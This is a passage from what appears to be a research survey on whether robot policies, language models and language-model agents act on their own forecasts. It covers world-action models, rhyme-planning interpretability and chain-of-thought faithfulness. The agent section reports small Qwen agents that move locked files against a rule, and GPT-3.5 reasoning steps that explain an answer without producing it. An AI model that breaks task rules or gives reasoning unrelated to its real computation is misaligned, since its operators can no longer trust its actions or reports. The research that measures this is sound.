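In September, Zhou and colleagues made the comparison in less familiar conditions. They trained two policies with the same architecture, data and training budget, which differed only in whether the attention mask let the action tokens read the future tokens. The table shows how often each policy succeeded on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and its variants.

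| Test | With access to the future | Without access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% | 0.90 |
| Changed conditions | 67.72% | 53.75% | 13.97 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% | 8.45 |
| New tasks, no training data | 6.25% | 2.10% | 4.15 |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% | 64.00 |

The changed conditions come from the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which varies the camera, lighting, layout and four other factors. The gap was smallest for new backgrounds (54.7% against 52.0%) and largest for reworded instructions (94.8% against 73.3%), so access to the future helps with more than unfamiliar images.

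Access also made a large difference on RoboTwin when training data was scarce. With ten demonstrations per task instead of roughly 550, the policy with access succeeded in 35.0% of trials and the policy without it in 4.8%.

The result for new tasks with video is the most informative about how the future tokens help. The video part trained on recordings of the new tasks, but the action part did not train on the corresponding actions. If the robot can do these tasks, the action part must be getting guidance from the video part. The recordings raised success by about 64 points in the policy that could read the future tokens and by about 4 points in the policy that could not.

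The size of the advantage in changed conditions is less certain than its direction. Wang and colleagues report 59.1% and 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus for the same two designs, a gap of 7.6 points rather than 14. Tang and colleagues found a gap of about 16 points with their own versions of the designs.

### A forecast inside the noise

Zhou and colleagues then took a policy trained with access to the future and limited how far it could denoise its video. They ran the video part between one and ten times, then froze the features it supplied while the action part finished its steps. With a single run, the future tokens given to the video part were pure noise, and no picture had formed.

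That single run gave nearly all of the benefit. In four tests on one group of LIBERO tasks, it beat the policy without access by 8.2 to 89.8 percentage points. Further runs of the video part added at most 1.8 points, and in one test every longer setting did worse than a single run.

Noise can help because the network has to forecast in order to process it. At t = 1 the mixture contains nothing of the real future, so the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

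ε − E[y | current image and instruction]

where E stands for the average over all the futures that could follow. A network that has learned this estimate has computed an average future, even though it has not yet generated any particular one. For example, if a cup could end up on either of two shelves, the average would be something like a faint cup on each, and later steps would settle on one shelf. The action part reads activations from inside the video part, not its final output, so it may use only some of this forecast.

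Alternatively, the extra tokens may help simply by giving the network more room to compute. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained policies with zeros or learned vectors in place of the noise. In changed conditions, success fell from 87.5% to 65.3% with zeros and 59.8% with learned vectors. On new tasks with video, it fell from 97.2% to about 10% with either replacement. Extra room alone is therefore not enough to produce the original success rates. But the video part had learned in its earlier training to process noise, not zeros, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch. The noise may bring out useful features of the video model other than the forecast.

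They also built a policy, Simple-WAM, that always stops after one pass and was trained with pure noise in about half of its examples. It succeeded in 79.5% of the LIBERO-Plus trials, compared with 67.7% for full denoising, and took about a quarter of the time to produce each set of actions. Its advantage came mainly from trials that changed the camera image. Zhou and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar image can spoil a generated future, and that leaving the future as noise avoids this. If they are right, the generated video does influence the actions, but sometimes makes them worse.

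Simple-WAM also did better than the policy without access on a real two-armed robot, succeeding in 69.2% of trials compared with 25.2% when the researchers changed the lighting, layout or background. *iWAM* (2026) and *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) describe similar designs, in which a policy uses a single pass of a video model to extract information about the future without generating a video.

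### Separate policies and edits within one policy

Most of these comparisons are between policies that trained separately. Access to the future may change everything a policy learns, including how it processes the current image. A policy could therefore benefit from having had access in training even if the imagined future never affected its actions afterwards. Two quantities need to be kept apart:

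Design effect = success of a policy trained with access − success of one trained without it

Edit effect = success with the future as generated − success of the same policy with the future edited

The design effect and the edit effect are both causal effects, but they have different causes. We can use the design effect to decide which policy to build, and the edit effect to tell whether a finished policy's behaviour depends on what it imagines. Zhou and colleagues measured an edit effect when they varied the number of denoising steps in one policy, and design effects when they compared policies with different masks.

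Tang and colleagues measured both. For the design effect, they compared two kinds of policy that could read the imagined future with matched policies that couldn't. Comparing separately trained policies cannot establish whether the imagined future affects actions at run time, so Tang and colleagues then edited the future inside the two policies that could read it, either by mixing noise into the future frames or by swapping the order of the two frames. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each edit.

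| Measure | RoboCasa-GR1 (familiar) | LIBERO-Plus (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect of access, in points | −2.3 and −4.0 | +16.1 and +14.9 |
| Change in actions with noisy content | under 1% | under 1% |
| Change in actions with reversed order | 2.3% to 2.4% | 12.8% to 14.4% |
| Success lost with reversed order, in points | 6.1 to 11.1 | 24.2 to 32.4 |

In familiar conditions the two effects have opposite signs. Policies with access to the future did slightly worse than policies without it, but reversing the future made them do even worse, which shows that they had come to depend on it. An engineer who looked only at the design effect might conclude that these policies ignore their imagined futures.

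### Does reversing the future test its use or damage the network?

Reversed frames may produce off-distribution activations, which can disrupt a policy whether or not it normally uses the forecast. The noise test partly eases this concern. Mixing noise into the same tokens barely changed the actions, so these policies don't break down at every disturbance.

But the noise test may be too weak a control, because noise is probably a much more ordinary input for these policies than reversed frames. A policy that denoises video and actions together is trained on future frames at many levels of noise, but probably rarely, if ever, on frames in the wrong order.

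For the same reason, it is too early to conclude that the order of the frames matters but their content doesn't. Even the strongest noise left part of the original content in place. Reversing the order also changes the content at each position, since the token for the near future now shows the far future. A policy that used the near-future token to choose where to move its gripper would then get the wrong input, even if it made no use of the order itself.

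The direction of the change in actions would be better evidence than its size. Suppose the imagined video shows a gripper moving down towards a cup, and researchers reverse the frames so that the gripper rises. A policy that follows the video should lower its gripper less, or even raise it, whereas a policy merely disrupted by the reversal should make errors in all directions. Researchers could also insert the imagined future from a matched scene in which the cup is on the other side, and check whether the arm goes to that side.

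The large effect of reversal is compatible with the finding that pure noise is enough for good performance, because reversal gives the policy false information instead of merely removing information. The fallback agent in the two-door example likewise did well when its prediction was missing and badly when it was false.

Policies lost 6 to 11 points in familiar conditions and 24 to 32 in unfamiliar ones, but some of that gap could come from the tasks and the robots. The familiar tests used a humanoid robot with two dexterous hands, and the unfamiliar ones used a different set of tasks. A smaller margin for error in unfamiliar conditions cannot fully explain the gap, because the actions themselves changed about six times as much. Making the same edit on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus would show how much of the increase is due to unfamiliarity.

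Tests on a real robot suggest that the effect also depends on the stage of the task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five long tasks, such as handing over a plate, with 100 trials each. They disturbed the near, middle or far part of the imagined future and measured how much less often the robot completed each stage. The middle and far parts mattered most while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it, and the near part mattered most during grasping, handover and placement. General damage to the network would not easily make the most important part change with what the robot was doing.

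The other test by Zhu and colleagues is harder to interpret. When they prevented the action part from reading the imagined future, a larger share of the failures occurred during search and approach. But these are shares of failed trials rather than failure rates, and a robot that fails during its approach never attempts to grasp.

How often a robot takes in a new image can hide or magnify the effect of disrupting its forecasts. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) disabled attention heads that track predicted motion in several world action models, with random heads as a control. Success rates fell more in two models, Motus and Cosmos3-Edge, which carry out a whole series of actions before taking in a new image and so leave errors in the predicted motion uncorrected. A robot that takes in a new image after every few movements could recover from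 the same errors, so its success rate would understate how much the forecast influences each action.

### A forecast that the action part barely reads

Fast-WAM generates no future frames when it acts, but its activations for the current image still contain a forecast. In November, Wang and colleagues reported the results of erasing this forecast.

They erased the forecast from four consecutive layers of the 30 at a time. A value of 1 in the table means the actions changed as much as they would with fresh random noise.

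| Layers | Forecast erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Erasing the forecast changed the actions less than fresh noise did, except in the last four layers. Wang and colleagues describe the effects as nearly indistinguishable from those of random erasure. That seems too strong, since erasing the forecast had a larger effect than random erasure in all five groups of layers, and about three quarters larger in layers 18–21. These results fit a small influence of the forecast on the actions better than no influence.

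The test may also underestimate the forecast's influence. Wang and colleagues erased the forecast from only four layers, so the action part could still read it from the other 26. They also did not erase any part of the forecast that they could predict from the demonstrated action and the robot's state, which may be the part that matters most for choosing an action. For example, if the robot was about to lift a cup, the erasure would have left much of the forecast that the cup would rise intact.

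Their other measurements also suggest a weak connection between the forecast and the action. In each layer, they found the eight directions to which the action was most sensitive, then tested how well a probe could predict the future from those directions alone. In the last layer, the probe explained 41% of the variation in the main component of the future change, compared with 71% for eight random directions and 89% for the whole layer. The network therefore contains a good forecast, but mostly in directions that have little effect on the action.

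Wang and colleagues built a new policy, RelayWAM, to connect the two. It adds one *transition token* for each action the robot is about to take. From layer 14 onwards, these tokens collect information from the video part that is relevant to the instruction, the robot's state and the current draft of the action. The action part reads the tokens. RelayWAM still generates no future frames when it acts. The additions make up less than 0.6% of the network's size.

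Applying the same erasure to layers 12–20 of RelayWAM clearly changed its actions. This makes the weak result for Fast-WAM more convincing, because it shows that the method can detect when a policy uses its forecast.

Wang and colleagues also trained four policies to separate the effect of the new connection from the effect of video prediction. The table shows the policies' success on LIBERO-Plus.

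| Connection | No video prediction in training | Video prediction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% | 51.5% |
| With transition tokens | 56.4% | 72.0% |

Video prediction added 5.2 points with the original connection and 15.6 with the transition tokens. These gains come from comparing model designs, so they can't show by themselves that RelayWAM acts on its forecast. The tokens added 10.1 points even without video prediction in training, so part of their benefit comes from giving the action part better access to the current image. But together with the erasure result, the threefold increase in the gain from video prediction suggests that the forecast became more useful because the action part could access it.

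RelayWAM also did better than the 59.1% that Wang and colleagues report for the version of Fast-WAM that generates video while acting. A policy can therefore perform well in unfamiliar conditions without generating video, although it may need a forecast that its action part can use.

### Choosing between imagined outcomes

A policy can also use its imagination more deliberately, by simulating the results of several possible actions and picking the best action. These simulations are counterfactual because the robot will carry out at most one of the actions. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) describes a method that picks one of several sampled futures together with its actions, and reports that early mismatches between imagined and real frames correlate with failure, though this doesn't show that the mismatches cause it.

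*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much a robot can gain from choosing in this way. The obvious method mostly measures luck. It saves a moment in a simulator, tries each candidate action once from there and counts how often at least one succeeds. If 16 identical candidates each have a 50% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, even though choosing between them makes no difference.

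Gao and colleagues therefore tried each candidate several times, using some of the attempts to pick the best candidate and another to score it. With 16 actions sampled from the policy, the simple method suggested a large gain, but only 9% of it remained in this fairer test. The candidates were nearly identical, typically leaving the robot's hand within a few millimetres of the same place. When the candidates instead moved the hand by about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres along different axes, choosing the best one could raise success by 4.5 to 16 points over the policy's own action.

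The researchers then had a model called Cosmos Policy imagine the outcome of each candidate action. Probes trained on the imagined futures ranked the candidates about as well as probes trained on the futures that really followed, with average rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.15 respectively in one set of tests. Both correlations are low, but the correlation for the model's own *value head*, the component that estimates the chance of success, was only 0.01. The value head's scores distinguished promising situations from hopeless ones but not better actions from worse ones in the same situation, so they made almost no use of the informative differences between the imagined outcomes.

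A probe on the imagined future might only be detecting the candidate action, which the model receives as an input, so Gao and colleagues removed everything that a probe on the action tokens could explain. The correlation for the future tokens fell from 0.23 to 0.11, so the imagined future contained some information of its own.

They used these results to build a selector for Cosmos Policy. One probe estimates whether the policy's own action is about to fail. If it predicts failure, the policy imagines 12 alternatives, and another probe picks one. The success rate rose from 76.9% to 81.6% on new episodes of the training tasks, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks that weren't used to train the selector.

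As in MuZero, the path from simulation to action is part of the design, so showing that it exists doesn't require editing activations. It is less clear that the imagined outcomes improved the choices. Picking alternatives at random lowered success by 1.9 points per decision, while the selector raised it by 2.0, so the choice of alternative matters. But in a separate comparison within the training tasks, a version given only the current situation and the direction of each alternative gained 1.9 points, against 2.5 for the full selector, so most of the improvement there was possible without imagined outcomes. Running the same comparison on unseen tasks would show whether imagination matters more when the selector can't rely on what worked before.

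## Do language models use what they predict about their own later words?

Language models use forecasts of their own words over short distances. For example, a model can write "an" instead of "a" because it forecasts "accountant" as the next word, and editing that forecast changes the article. The evidence is weaker for forecasts that span a whole line of verse. The rhyme required at the end of a line often influences the words before it, but in most models this influence could come directly from the previous line rather than from a forecast of the last word.

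Researchers study this with rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the second has to end in a word that rhymes with it, but the model won't write that word for about eight more tokens. Researchers can check the words in between for signs that the model was preparing for the rhyme. In terms of the two-door example, the first line is the observation, a forecast of the second line's last word is the prediction, and the words the model writes are its actions.

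### Planning forwards and backwards

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts. *Forward planning* means representing some property of a later word, such as its rhyme, at an earlier point in the text. *Backward planning* means using that representation to choose the words that lead up to it. People do both when they tell a joke with the punchline in mind and word the set-up to suit it.

A model can also rhyme without planning, by writing most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and picking a rhyming word when it reaches the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation.

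Forward planning can also occur alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect that word.

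Researchers differ in what they require for planning. Maar and colleagues require only that the model represent a property of the later word and use it while producing the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen require a representation that causes a specific word or concept to appear and makes the earlier words suit it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* requires the representation to influence every token leading up to the planned word.

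### "Rabbit" or "habit"

According to Maar and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) were the first to study this kind of planning in poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, Lindsey and colleagues found *features* for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to respond to a single concept.

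When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also inject a word that did not rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the second line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is good evidence of a plan because both words rhyme with "grab it". The first line required the same rhyme before and after the edit, so the model could not have used that line to determine which of the two words to prepare for. Yet the words before the rhyme changed from a comparison ("like a starving") to a description ("a powerful").

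However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce.

### Steering 23 models and patching 14

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a different rhyme by editing a single token, and sampled 1,000 couplets for each of 20 pairs of rhymes. Most of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering. The main exceptions were two small models that rarely rhymed even without steering. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with one billion parameters or more.

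Ma and Rui tested 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and reached a very different conclusion. In many of these models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, but patching in an activation from a line with another rhyme had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the second line took the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%), and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of opening lines.

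Ma and Rui found these effects by replacing activations in one layer at a time. They also replaced the activations at a token in all layers at once, so that no later layer could undo the edit. The table shows how often the second line then ended in the new rhyme.

| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
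| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten models not shown, replacing the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7% of completions.

The two studies report similar measurements but disagree about what an edit at the last word of the first line shows. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma2 models. When they repeated their experiment on the three largest models with steering instead of patching, they again found that the line break mattered only in Gemma3 27B.

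### A stored plan or a cue to reread

When a language model writes a token, its attention heads can read information from all the earlier tokens. Suppose a researcher changes the activation at "fright" to resemble the activation for a word that rhymes with "fear". When the model later retrieves the rhyme, it gets the new one, much as if someone had rewritten the first line. The equivalent for a robot would be changing the camera image instead of the forecast. Any model that can rhyme should respond to this edit, even one that writes the line without planning it and retrieves the rhyme only before the last word.

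Hanna and Ameisen found such a mechanism in the larger Qwen-3 models they studied. These models show little sign of planning when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to line endings in verse become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme's sound into the second.

The researchers tested this account by editing the features. When they strengthened the near-end-of-line features at the start of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. When they suppressed these features, the same models rhymed in fewer than 20% of couplets, although the researchers had chosen couplets that the models normally rhymed.

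Patching at the line break is more informative, because it leaves the last word of the first line unchanged. If the second line still takes the new rhyme, the model must be using what it stored at the line break. But it may have stored only a copy of the cue. Ma and Rui counted every rhyme with "fear" as a success, so an activation that means "rhyme with fear" would pass their test even if the model had not yet represented any particular word.

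Steering between two words that rhyme with each other, such as "rabbit" and "habit", better distinguishes a plan from a cue. Maar and colleagues tried this with "night" and "light" after a first line that ended in "tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They describe this effect as weaker than that of steering from one rhyme to another, and suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

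The 50% in Gemma3 27B is still evidence that something more specific than a rhyme influences the line. But Maar and colleagues report it for a single prompt, and they made the steering vector from a handful of opening lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. The vector may therefore also have encoded what those lines were about. For example, it could have steered the poem toward the subject of darkness, which would make "night" more likely even if the model had not planned to use it.

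### Do the earlier words suit the new rhyme?

Maar and colleagues answer the objection about cues by pointing out that steering changes more than the last word. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new words "bathed in a golden" lead naturally to "light".

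To measure this, they gave each model the second lines it had written, without the first lines or the final words, and asked it to supply the missing word. Without the first line, the model could recover the original rhyme only from the other words in the second line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. They recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as reliably as they recovered the original rhyme from unsteered ones.

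This rules out the simplest kind of improvisation, in which the rhyme has no influence until the last word. But a model could get the same result by looking back at the cue in the first line a few words before the end and choosing a phrase such as "bathed in a golden" to lead up to "light". That would meet Maar and colleagues' definition of backward planning, even though the model would be relying on the first line rather than a stored plan.

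The meaning of the rhyming words may also explain part of the result. Many words that rhyme with "night" have to do with light or sight. A steering vector made from lines that end in such words might make the second line describe something bright, and the model would then fill the gap with "light" because it fits the subject. Researchers could test for this by making the vectors from lines on the same subjects in both rhyme groups.

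Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models and got a mostly negative result. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40% of second lines then took the new rhyme, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% in the largest model. The words in the middle of the line also changed more than they would through random sampling.

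Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether the changed words led up to the new rhyme better than the original words. They removed the last word from both versions of the line and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either version, so the changed words did not seem to lead up to it any better.

The two tests may have given different results because Hanna and Ameisen continued to steer towards the new rhyme while the model filled the gap, so it could get the rhyme from the steering whether or not the rest of the line led up to it. In the test by Maar and colleagues, the model doesn't see the first line and has only the words leading up to the rhyme to use, so this test should detect weaker preparation. It is also more open to the explanation based on meaning, because their steering vectors contain everything that differs on average between two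 groups of lines, while Hanna and Ameisen edited only features they had identified with sounds. Running Maar and colleagues' test on the lines from Hanna and Ameisen's experiment would show which difference matters.

### Which heads carry the rhyme?

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line in the early layers changes the rhyme. Around layer 30, patching that word loses most of its effect, and patching the line break starts to change the rhyme. Ma and Rui call this a handoff because the information that determines the rhyme seems to move from the word to the line break.

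To find the attention heads responsible, they replaced the output of one head at a time at the line break, but no single replacement had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how much attention each paid from the line break to the last word, and replaced the top heads together. Replacing one, two or three did almost nothing, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. Replacing fewer heads may have had little effect because the remaining heads still supplied the original rhyme.

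With path patching, which passed on only the effect of changing the last word, the same five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. The test used only five pairs of lines, so the 90% and the difference between 46% and 57% are uncertain. Random groups of heads and heads chosen for their attention to the comma never changed the rhyme, so the contrast with them is much clearer. Enlarging the group eventually weakened the effect, to 32% with fifteen heads.

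These experiments show that the five heads can carry a new rhyme to the line break and that the model will then follow it. Ma and Rui caution that the model may respond to this information only when someone inserts it, not in normal operation.

Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, but its second lines led most reliably to the right rhyme when neither was. This suggests that the model normally makes some use of the line break, though it can rhyme and plan well without it.

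In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found attention heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the words of the second. They steered the model at the line break and looked at places in four couplets where this changed the next word. They then ran the model without steering but gave just two heads their outputs from the steered run, which reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect. These heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they usually make a large difference only towards its end. So even a model that stores the rhyme at the line break may do much of its preparation late in the second line.

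### Short plans and larger models

Questions and definitions avoid the problem of the cue because the answer does not appear in the prompt. Maar and colleagues steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering toward a new answer made the model write the article it required, "a" or "an", more often before writing the answer itself.

Hanna and Ameisen traced how this happens in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that translate the activity of a model's MLP layers into more interpretable features. When the 14-billion-parameter model reads "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" become active and strengthen other features that promote "an".

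Setting the forecast features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When a model had failed to choose "an", making these features five times as strong raised the probability of "an", while doing the same to random features did not help. The edits had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common and may be the models' default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the edit worked only because the "accountant" features happen to push directly towards "an". When they repeated the edit while holding all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. Most of the effect therefore normally passes through intermediate steps, as it would if the model computed which article the forecast word required.

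This ability grows with model size. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Small models also wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, but they did not use the number to choose the verb before it.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer active forecast features when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. Strengthening these features also improved their performance. Both results suggest that the models failed mainly because their forecast was weak or missing, not because they ignored it.

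Maar and colleagues tested whether Gemma3 27B could plan slightly further ahead. In one prompt, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the model had to work out how many were left. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. When the researchers steered it towards the answer 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

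This does not quite show that the model chose the verb because of the number. The steering vector came from questions whose answers differed in both number and grammar, so it could have changed the verb and the number separately. Steering also worked unusually well on this prompt. On average, it changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

Predictions of words further ahead seem to have less influence. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, probes could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt. But when the researchers replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to another animal, the story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. They doubt that the models were planning at all, because the words before the animal, such as "small, curious"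 before "fox", would have suited many other animals.

They also found a few features that promote a specific word just before it appears. Strengthening the feature for "night" could make a model end a sentence about a cat with "in the night", adding words that lead into "night" as well as the word itself. The larger models did this more often, but even in the largest, only about 10% of the texts written with a strengthened feature were coherent, contained the word and adapted the preceding words to it.

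Larger models do not always plan further ahead. In Ma and Rui's experiments, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters made no measurable use of the line break, while the Gemma model with 27 billion did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model must learn how to prepare for a word in each kind of sentence, as well as which word is coming. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. Even if the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that reinforcement learning on text the model has written itself could create more pressure to plan, because the model would have to continue from its own earlier words.

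## Do language-model agents act on the consequences they write down or look up?

Language-model agents often act on their own written reasoning. When researchers replace it with reasoning written for a different situation, the agents tend to take the action that fits the new text. It is less clear that they act on the consequences predicted in the text, because the text usually also contains a decision they can simply carry out. Agents can also look up consequences in a simulator, but in a study of nine models, six did worse with a simulator than without one.

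Written reasoning is easier to edit than a prediction inside the network. A researcher can cut it short, change it or have the model write it again without touching the activations, as long as the model accepts reasoning it didn't write.

### Instruction, reasoning and answer

Let Z be the instruction, X the written reasoning and Y the answer. They form the same graph as O, P and A, with the arrows Z → X, X → Y and Z → Y.

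Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used average treatment effects to test which of the two arrows into the answer a model relies on. They calculated

effect of reasoning = E[Y | Z, do(X)] − E[Y | Z]

effect of instruction = E[Y | X, do(Z)] − E[Y | X]

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each formula compares an edited version with the unedited one while the other variable stays fixed.

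The researchers corrupted the reasoning by replacing its numbers with random digits or, in logic problems, negating the last third of its statements. They altered the instruction by rewording it or adding a sentence that suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 answered correctly.

| Task | Unedited | Errors in reasoning | Correct reasoning supplied | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
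| School word problems | 74.2% | 1.8% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 22.8% |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 0% | 63.8% | 41.2% |

On word problems, the model relied on its reasoning and ignored the suggested answer. On addition problems, errors in the reasoning had little effect, and more than 60% of written solutions with errors still ended in the right sum. But a wrong suggestion changed most answers, even though the reasoning stayed the same. The written steps for addition were closer to an explanation of the answer than to the calculation that produced it.

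Bao and colleagues sorted 24 combinations of model and task by whether the reasoning and the instruction had statistically significant effects on the answer. Both did in 10 combinations, only the instruction did in 5, only the reasoning did in 4, and neither did in 5.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which think at length before they write out their steps. In 19 of 30 combinations of model and task, only the reasoning affected the answer, compared with 9 of 30 for ordinary language models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, showed this pattern in five of six tasks each. Three smaller models that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output showed it in three of six tasks each.

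These counts depend heavily on the cut-off for significance. With GPT-3.5's own reasoning held fixed, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on one logic test and 1.7 points on another. Only the smaller drop was significant, probably because that test had 600 questions and the other had 204. GPT-4's classification on school word problems also changed between the two studies, from relying only on the reasoning to relying on neither.

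In DeepSeek-R1, replacing the thinking with random content had no significant effect on any task if the written steps stayed in place. This test measures only the thinking's direct effect on the answer. The thinking may still affect the answer indirectly by determining the written steps, which do affect the answer.

Random digits may also lower accuracy just by confusing the model. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a more specific test. It changes one intermediate value, computes the answer that should follow, and counts how often the model gives that answer. An edit that preserves the meaning serves as a control.

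### Cutting, replacing and swapping an agent's reasoning

Cutting a model's reasoning short shows when its choice settles, but not which of the earlier sentences influenced that choice. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted their grid-world model, the probability of the direction it eventually took averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the model's preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

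Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, replaced the reasoning of two small Qwen models acting as file-management agents. The agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The system sometimes announces that a file's lock has changed without saying whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history. The table shows the share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule, depending on the text before the command.

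| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large. The dots gave the model as many extra tokens as the reasoning did and did not help, so the content of the reasoning matters. Both agents often moved files that the table listed as locked, so an accurate description of the situation wasn't enough either.

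Mouseli and Moayedi then built pairs of histories that differ only in whether one file starts out locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of the 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the locked version, but in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. When the history changed but the reasoning stayed the same, the model's decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. Most of the history's effect on that decision therefore passed through the written reasoning.

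Okcu and colleagues found a similar dependence when they attached the reasoning from one decision to the prompt for another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with the attached reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally taken for that prompt.

In a robot policy that writes out its reasoning, the instruction seems to keep more direct influence on the robot's actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that corrupting the instruction lowered the robot's success rate from 97.3% to 11.5%, and that supplying the correct reasoning under the same corrupted instruction raised it to 59.3%. The remaining 38-point gap could come from the instruction's direct effect or from the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning.

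### Reversing a predicted consequence

Suppose an agent writes, "If I move this file, I will break the rule, so I'll leave it alone." The sentence contains a predicted consequence and a decision. Swapping in a whole new text changes both, and the agent may just carry out the new decision. Reversing only the consequence would better test whether the agent acts on its prediction.

In the closest result, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about whether the file was locked and left the rest of the finished reasoning alone. The move changed in only one pair. The agents seem to have followed the plan in the text even when it no longer matched the stated facts. The edited statements describe the present, but editing a forecast would have the same problem if the old decision stayed in the text after it.

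Despite this result, the facts may still have mattered when the model wrote the plan. To test that, a researcher has to delete everything after the edited statement and let the model continue from there. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes this procedure in Pearl's notation. The intervention do(sₖ = s′ₖ) replaces step k of the reasoning with one that contradicts it, and the agent then regenerates every later step.

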